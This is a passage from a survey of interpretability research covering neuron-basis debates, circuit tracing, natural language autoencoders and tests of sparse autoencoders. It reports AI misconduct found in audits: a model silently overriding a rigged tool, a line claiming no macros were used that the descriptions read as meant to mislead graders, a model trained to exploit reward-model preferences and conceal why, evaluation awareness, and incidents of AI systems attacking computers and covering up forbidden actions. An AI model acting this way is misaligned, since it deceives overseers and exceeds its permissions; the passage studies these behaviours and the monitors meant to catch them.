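Many of the remaining odd neurons fit a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern, then extends to others related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The triggers might look unrelated in the finished neuron, but they are connected through its training history. A monitor would still have to handle all the triggers.

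### Goodfire's tests of the idea

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026) tested the argument more systematically, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router sends every token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks, called experts. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

Tigges and colleagues first asked how many neurons matter at any moment. At each layer and token, they kept the most strongly activated neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

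This partly answers the objection, also made to Anthropic's latents, that a label fits the strong activations but not the far more common weak ones. If weak activations have little effect, a label that ignores them loses little. There is still some damage, however, and Gao and colleagues showed for GPT-4 that a small-looking rise in loss can correspond to a large amount of training compute.

The researchers next tested what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drove its activation and which later ones used its output. They grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A few had more, such as a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes.

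The study includes random directions as a baseline for this part. This control is essential because Bolukbasi and colleagues had found random directions that looked coherent. Unless neurons clearly outperform random directions, tidy modes might reflect the clustering method or the text more than anything special about neurons.

Finally, AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Another model then used the descriptions in several ways:

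| Test of a description | Result |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the neuron will fire in a given passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulate a strongly active neuron token by token | 73% of the repairable damage from removing it |
| Write text to activate the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first result comes from the least demanding test. EleutherAI had found that even a vague explanation can pass a test against random passages, and near misses would be harder. Writing new text that strongly activates the neuron is better evidence, because a vague description would give the writer little guidance. When EleutherAI had a model write passages to fit explanations of autoencoder latents, many of the explanations failed.

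The simulation result applies only when a neuron is strongly active. The researchers removed a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, and replaced its activity with values guessed from its description. These values undid 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could undo.

Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but they claim that each neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions, which people can describe briefly. This is weaker than claiming that each neuron represents one concept, and it shifts the debate from what a neuron responds to towards how the model uses it.

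### What a neuron adds

Before Goodfire reconsidered neurons, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons were as sparse a set of units as autoencoder latents, and they used the neurons to trace circuits. Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that many transcoder latents were copies of single neurons is consistent with this result.

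Two researchers at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), then made their own case for neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published on 23 November 2026, examined what each neuron contributes to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the Gospel writer John. These inputs are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron contributes "John" to the output. An automated description of the text that activates the neuron never mentioned the name.

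In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

These results are compatible with many neurons being polysemantic in the old sense. The neuron is useful for tracing how the model produces "John", because its contribution is clear, but it can't reliably detect password cracking, since it also activates on the Bible. "Monosemantic" can mean either that a neuron has a clear effect on the output or that it activates on only one kind of input, and much of the disagreement over the 90% figure comes from treating these properties as the same.

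The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tested neurons on safety tasks, selecting them without training a dictionary or collecting labelled examples. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained with labels. Google DeepMind found the same weakness in autoencoders, which, unlike neurons, require separate training. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

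### Objections and replies

Several researchers thought the reaction to Cammarata's essay had gone too far. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic view of the field.

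Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right. Good labels for every neuron would be like a list of a machine's parts. They would not explain how hundreds of thousands of neurons together produce a plan for a program or a decision to deceive someone. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, that the work was not a full solution, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

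The most detailed published challenge concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. The post reports tests on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each, the researchers set the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons the model needed on each token. In all four families of ordinary models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number:

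| Family | Model sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. The 27B model has 62 layers, so 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer. Goodfire's Llama autoencoders describe a layer's activations with about 100 latents. This comparison is unfair to neurons in one respect, because an autoencoder leaves out part of the activation and nobody matched the two methods on how much they raise the loss. Still, a person trying to follow everything a large model does on one token would have a great many neurons to interpret.

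inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out an expert that processes every token. Counting it, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together is more efficient and needs 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens before they reached an expert. The researchers have not yet checked this in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

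None of this tests the 90% claim, because a neuron can have one clear job even if the model needs 286,000 neurons at a time. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study and invited Goodfire to point out mistakes in its first study.

### If the neurons are clean

If Goodfire is right, the case for autoencoders and transcoders trained on feed-forward blocks would weaken the most, because researchers turned to them thinking the neurons were unreadable. Neurons don't require training a dictionary, which took 110 petabytes of stored data for Gemma Scope 2. They introduce no reconstruction error, because they are part of the computation itself. Two groups studying the same model would also start from the same units, whereas Paulo and Belrose showed that autoencoders trained with different random seeds learn different sets of features.

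Neurons might even revive part of Elhage and colleagues' hope of listing everything in a model. Gemma 3 27B has about 1.3 million feed-forward neurons, which AI agents could plausibly label. But even a complete list of neurons could miss some concepts, because a model could represent a concept through a combination of neurons, none of which is specific to it. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's test with two-word phrases, transcoder latents did far better than single neurons, which suggests this is common for very specific concepts.

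The case for autoencoders on the residual stream is stronger. Goodfire's two Llama autoencoders, like OpenAI's work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's on Claude 3 Sonnet, decompose activations between blocks, where individual coordinates have no special meaning. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because every layer shares the residual stream and so it needs much more compression. Linsefors argues that packing features into the neurons would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the packing saved. Linsefors also cites a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components. It found fewer working components in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons.

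If Linsefors is right, researchers could use neurons to trace what the feed-forward blocks compute and keep autoencoders for reading the residual stream between them. Feed-forward neurons cannot account for everything in that stream because attention blocks also write to it. Even for reading the stream, an autoencoder would have to beat simpler tools such as linear probes on the task at hand.

### OpenAI's offer and the embedded researchers

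The neuron argument attracted interest outside research. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke several times with Goodfire, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to the same publication's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) account of the report, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire, whose backers include Anthropic, turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable if it didn't sell.

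The companies agreed on a smaller arrangement. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would examine OpenAI's models from within the company. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will use their own platform to study the models' internal activity, mainly to monitor and debug training runs and check alignment. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers to use in making safety improvements, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

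Mowshowitz welcomed the extra work on interpretability but thought it looked much like a contract job. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Apollo Research will publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could work against their developers, and OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Goodfire's role, by contrast, is closer to helping OpenAI repair its models than to judging them for the public. But the work will let interpretability researchers try their methods on the training of a leading model, whereas earlier tests of neurons relied on open models.

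## Anthropic's move from sparse features to written explanations

Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet could list the concepts active on a token, but they could not show how the model got from one concept to the next. In March 2025 the company published circuit tracing, a method for showing this. A year later its researchers were training language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences, and in December 2026 the interpretability team said its focus had moved away from fully explaining how models work.

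### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replace a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder, like the ones EleutherAI trained, covers a single block. In the cross-layer version, each latent still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can contribute to the output of the block there and of every later block. The prediction for the block at layer l is

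ŷ_l = Σ W_dec(k→l) z_k, summed over layers k from 1 to l

Here z_k is the list of latents that read at layer k, and W_dec(k→l) is the decoder matrix that carries them to layer l. Cross-layer latents can make explanations much shorter. If five blocks in a row each strengthen the same concept, five ordinary transcoders need one latent each, but a single cross-layer latent can cover all five blocks.

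To explain the model's answer to a particular prompt, researchers run the original model and record its attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one. They hold these patterns fixed, along with the factors the model uses to normalise its activations. Each latent then contributes to the inputs of later latents in proportion to its own value. If a latent has a value of 2 and a weight of 0.3 on a later latent, it adds 0.6 to the later latent's input. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows from the prompt, through the latents, to the next token.

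In the best-known example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit", and latents for that word were already active at the end of the first line. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the "rabbit" concept, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. It had apparently chosen the rhyme first and then written the line to end with it.

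The team got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary of the paper, the largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's most likely next token on only 50% of prompts. Anthropic acknowledged that even on short prompts the method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, and that some of the mechanisms it found might come from the tools rather than the model.

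Because the graph holds the attention patterns fixed, it also cannot show why the model drew on one word and not another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention in terms of features as well.

### A rigged calculator

Sparse features helped explain an odd result in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned a different answer.

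The researchers built an attribution graph from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. Latents for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem, so it had computed the answer before it used the tool. Its reply drew on both its own answer and the tool's, but more strongly on its own. This explains where the 491 came from, but not why the model didn't mention the disagreement when the system prompt instructed it to report results accurately.

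The auditors got this explanation from a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, rather than by searching through latents. They then used the graph to check it.

### From an activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder has the same goal as a sparse one, which is to rebuild an activation from a more readable description. The description is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of latents. Two language models do the work:

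1. The researchers take an activation vector h from a middle or late layer of the model they want to study, and scale it to length one.
2. The first model, the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe a vector and contains a placeholder token, which the researchers replace with h. It writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second model, the activation reconstructor, is a copy of the same model cut off at the layer that h came from. It reads only z and produces a vector ĥ.
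4. The score is the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖², and training tries to make it small.

The reconstructor is easy to train because its correct output is known. The verbalizer is harder because it has to choose words, and a small change in its weights doesn't gradually turn one word into another. The researchers therefore used reinforcement learning, with the negative of the reconstruction error as the reward. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to the lowest error more likely.

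Starting from plain copies of the model did not work, because the verbalizer had never been given a late-layer activation in place of a word and wrote nonsense. So the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five things a language model would most need to track to predict what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the pair explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%.

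That is in the same range as Anthropic's sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet, but the models, layers and scaling differed, so the figures don't show which method preserves more.

### Does the text mean what it appears to mean?

The reward doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. In some early runs without the summaries, the text did become garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. A penalty for drifting too far from the starting model probably helped, though the quality of the writing still fell steadily during training.

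The researchers also tested whether the descriptions included information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Results on five such tests improved during training for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small; Opus's score on a classification test, for example, rose from 83% to 86%, so most of the ability was there before reinforcement learning began. The tests are useful for comparing versions of the method, but a language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five, so they don't show that the method is needed.

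Editing a description can also change what the model does. The researchers returned to the couplet about the rabbit, this time with Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's activations. When the addition was strong enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

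A second experiment is more convincing because the edit did not name the answer. Opus had to give a random odd number, while its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, odd answers became more common than when they steered with a random direction. This suggests the description captured something the model used to choose the number. But the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment did not appear to work through Anthropic's public interface.

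### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For example, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the checkable claims in the descriptions and compare them with the source text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most of the false claims were related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not fix the problem.

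Anthropic's researchers looked for signs that could help a reader decide which claims to believe. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also generally increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to settle whether any single claim was true.

All these checks cover only claims about the model's input text. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model was planning or assuming, which nobody can look up. A claim could also recur because the verbalizer tends to make it. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and test the important ones in other ways.

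### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

This approach worked well on a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", which suggests that the word didn't cause the switch. In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model used it and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

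The pattern looked as if the model had learned to guess each user's "real" native language. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is probably the paper's best evidence that the method is useful, because the method led to a specific prediction that they could check without relying on the descriptions.

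The audit also covered whether the model could tell that it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, and it could use this to blackmail the engineer. Opus did not do so, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

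To measure this more widely, the team took 50 tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness of being tested if any of the 50 descriptions did. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4%, or two of 50, and both of those conversations were about designing evaluations.

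These rates are hard to interpret by themselves. With 50 descriptions per conversation, a false alarm on one description in a thousand would flag about 5% of conversations. The rate also changed as expected, which is more informative. It rose when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered it away. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

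The method can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the model's written responses mentioned suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did, partly because the descriptions covered only 50 tokens of a long response. But even descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it. Descriptions that don't mention a test are therefore weak evidence that the model believes a situation is real.

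Anthropic used the method again before releasing Claude Mythos Preview. In one example from the system card, the model had instructions not to use macros in a piece of code. It used one anyway and added a line stating that it hadn't. The descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever was grading the work, although the model had not written that it intended to do so.

### An audit that sparse features did not help

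Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared the two kinds of autoencoder on the model that Marks and colleagues had built with a hidden goal. The model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that reward models supposedly prefer, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal why.

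An AI auditor based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these preferences. With a natural language autoencoder, the auditor could succeed without access to the training data. A sparse autoencoder did not reliably help, whatever other tools the auditor had. The sparse autoencoder had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. An earlier study had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents, but someone looking for an unknown problem would not have those documents.

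The natural language autoencoder had one advantage in the comparison. Its verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had learned about the fake study too. If an activation represented chocolate in a recipe but nothing about reward models, the verbalizer might still have mentioned the study based on its own training. An auditor would still learn something important about the model's training, but the result is weaker evidence that the model was representing the study internally while it wrote the recipe.

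When the auditor could search only the original training text, it found the invented documents almost immediately, and the natural language autoencoder gave no further benefit. The autoencoder's descriptions also didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits the auditor found, but mainly helped it see what the habits had in common.

### Choosing between latents and sentences

A sparse autoencoder can represent only the directions in its dictionary, and someone has to label them. But its calculation is simple enough for a researcher to see exactly which part of the activation made a latent active.

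Text can express almost any concept, including combinations that no feature dictionary contains, and it needs no labelling. Its main limit is length, and the penalty during training keeps the language fairly close to normal. However, the reader has to trust two large language models, and can't tell which part of an activation led to a particular sentence or whether the verbalizer added its own inference. Researchers therefore have to judge which sentences to believe, instead of how to name latents.

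Each method may also miss things the other can find. A natural language autoencoder might read information that the model doesn't store as simple directions, but the model may be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model that has a hidden backdoor and cannot describe its trigger, even though methods that examine the activations directly can detect it. Written descriptions also don't explain how the model combines information across layers, which attribution graphs are meant to show.

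Written explanations also take far more computation per token than sparse autoencoders or linear probes. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation means generating about 5 million tokens of text, and the researchers consider anything longer impractical. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are therefore better suited to watching everything a model does.

Anthropic has also developed a simpler way to read activations, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many tokens to get one fixed linear map per layer. This map turns an activation into a list of words for the concepts it represents. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, 2026) improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. This version more reliably revealed the intermediate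 steps in a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap used readings from the original lens to help choose neurons for their safety tests.

### The December 2026 change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team explained how the team's work had changed over the past year. According to Lindsey, the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

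Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Lindsey also pointed to changes in the models themselves. Developers rely heavily on reading what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. The day before, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) had also warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

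The other pressure came from incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Anthropic needed to find out why and explain it publicly, and the answer often depended on what the model had been "thinking" at the time. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese article about the update, the team investigates such cases by changing the context, regenerating the response, and looking for the parts of the network involved. AI research agents have had some early success in finding those parts.

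The team is keeping its basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. Work on sparse autoencoders has also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) included a project by its research fellows on autoencoders that work with averages over a whole turn of conversation.

Tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production. Lindsey wrote that these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They can warn of problems that don't appear in a model's writing, but Anthropic still needs other safeguards to catch the problems they miss.

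## Independent tests of whether the features are real and useful

Much of the evidence for sparse autoencoders comes from the groups that trained them. From 2024 on, researchers at universities and small institutes, some working with members of Google DeepMind's team, tested the method more strictly. They examined whether an autoencoder recovers the features a model uses, whether people can understand its latents, and whether it beats simpler methods at a task. An autoencoder can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a latent with an accurate label might play no part in the model's computation, or it might steer the model less well than a plain instruction.

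### Feature absorption

A latent can seem to track a concept yet fail to activate on some obvious examples of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, showed this with an easily checked concept, a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and recorded which latents were active on the word. In one Gemma Scope autoencoder, latent 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". It activated on most such words but not on "short", although the model could name that word's first letter.

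Another latent, number 1085, fired on "short" instead and had absorbed the broader "starts with S" feature. Its decoder direction pointed only slightly towards "starts with S", about a fifth as much as the main latent's did. But the latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching it off damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other latent, but made little difference once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

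Training for sparsity favors a latent for "short" that also carries the "starts with S" direction. The word "short" always starts with S, so one latent carrying both directions gives the same reconstruction as two separate latents.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four invented features at right angles to one another. Feature 0 was present in 25% of inputs and each of the others in 5%. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered them perfectly. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the autoencoder learned one latent for "feature 0 without feature 1" and another for the two combined. Compared with using one latent per feature, this lowers the average number of active latents for the pair from 0.30 to 0.25 without reducing accuracy.

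The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in sparser ones. No autoencoder's first-letter latents performed as well as a linear probe. In the sparsest autoencoders, these latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In the least sparse, they missed few of the right words but often fired on the wrong ones. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where the main latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent has clearly replaced it.

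Spelling is a trivial concept, but the same pressure applies whenever a specific feature implies a general one. A latent for deception could fail to activate on a common kind of deception that has its own latent. Someone who read only the passages that activated the deception latent would not notice the missing cases.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

The first-letter test checks one kind of concept, but measuring what share of all features an autoencoder finds requires data whose features are known. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made such data from a list of 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, adding together about 20 at a time. To match the data, they trained autoencoders with 3,200 latents, about 20 of them active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine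 similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

When every feature was equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while plain TopK found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them the most common ones.

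This test is harsh because 20 active features in 100 dimensions is about three times as crowded as the 160 active latents in 2,304 dimensions that the same researchers used for Gemma 2 2B. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that the data contained enough information to recover the features, at least when they were equally common. TopK also needs the right k, which nobody knows for a language model. In another synthetic experiment, which Lamsiyah and colleagues cite, its recovery fell from 98.4% with k at 20 to 23.4% with k at 50.

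### Partly random autoencoders

On a real model, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether the usual scores would drop if they prevented an autoencoder from learning properly. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on Gemma 2 2B and restricted them in one of three ways:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- With a frozen encoder, the detectors are random, and training sets only their thresholds and the decoder.
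- With a "soft-frozen" decoder, the directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The scores barely dropped:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels in predicting when a latent fires | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy in classifying text with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
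| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen autoencoder, which gave the closest match on reconstruction and editing, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that point. The encoder is also free to learn. Autoencoders with completely random decoder directions did clearly worse on both tests, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring 0.57–0.62 on editing.

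The classification result is more damaging. With 225 active latents, the autoencoder with a random decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. Some latents in a dictionary of tens of thousands will match a given concept by chance, so finding one is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the model's features. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how the field evaluates autoencoders rather than of the method itself, and suggest requiring new designs to beat these baselines by a wide margin.

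### Autoencoders trained on untrained models

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. As a control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, which removed any consistent link between a token and its activations. They used EleutherAI's method to label 100 latents from each autoencoder and score the labels by fuzzing.

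For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, which agrees with Anthropic's test on a scrambled one-layer model.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about language, but it still maps each word to similar vectors every time. A sparse autoencoder trained on that network can therefore have a latent that detects a particular word, and a label naming the word will be correct. A high label score shows that the label predicts when the latent activates, but not that the latent represents anything the model learned.

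A simple measure of how many different tokens activate a latent did distinguish trained models from random ones. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while in random models most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues claim only that average label scores can't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in a trained model.

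Labels based on activating text can also miss what a latent does, as EleutherAI had found. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) instead calculated which tokens each latent's decoder direction makes more likely. A latent passed their test if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B.

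The other three-quarters may still be meaningful. The percentage depends on thresholds that the researchers chose, and a latent for an abstract idea such as flattery need not promote ten similar words. The test did identify latents with a predictable effect, though. In 88–100% of pairs, switching off a latent that passed changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparable latent that failed. Some of the latents that failed may mainly affect which earlier words the next layer draws on, which a list of passages would not reveal.

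### Classifying text in 113 datasets

If latents correspond to meaningful concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should need fewer examples and be less affected by bad data. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page, using the activations of Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. They built each autoencoder classifier by picking the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitting a logistic regression to them. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods applied to the original activations, including logistic regression, decision trees and a small neural network.

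The researchers compared two toolkits, one with the five standard methods and one that also included the autoencoder classifiers. For each task, they chose the method from each toolkit that did best on validation data, then measured it on separate test data. This mimics a practitioner who can't see the test results in advance. Validation data are misleading in the tests with wrong labels or unfamiliar text, so for those tests they compared a single autoencoder classifier with logistic regression.

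| Condition | How they tested it | Result for autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Up to 1,024 training examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with slightly worse results overall |
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 examples | No average gain |
| Unequal classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No gain over logistic regression |
| Unfamiliar text | Eight tasks with changes such as translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

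A latent for the phrase "living room" did poorly on unfamiliar text. It scored an almost perfect 0.99 in English, where guessing would score 0.5, but only 0.64 on text translated into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests had a similar outcome.

Anthropic had earlier reported that autoencoder classifiers had a slight advantage on a single dataset when they used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used the same approach, the autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods also had a good way to use the whole text, showing that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

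### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for steering a model and for detecting concepts in text. They used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they sampled 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly represented it. Methods that learn from examples received 144 per concept, all written by language models.

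The detection test included near misses, in which a word appeared in a different sense. For a concept such as riverbanks, this could be a passage about a bank that lends money. In the steering test, each method had to make the model work the concept into its answer to an ordinary request. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the request and for fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three:

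score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

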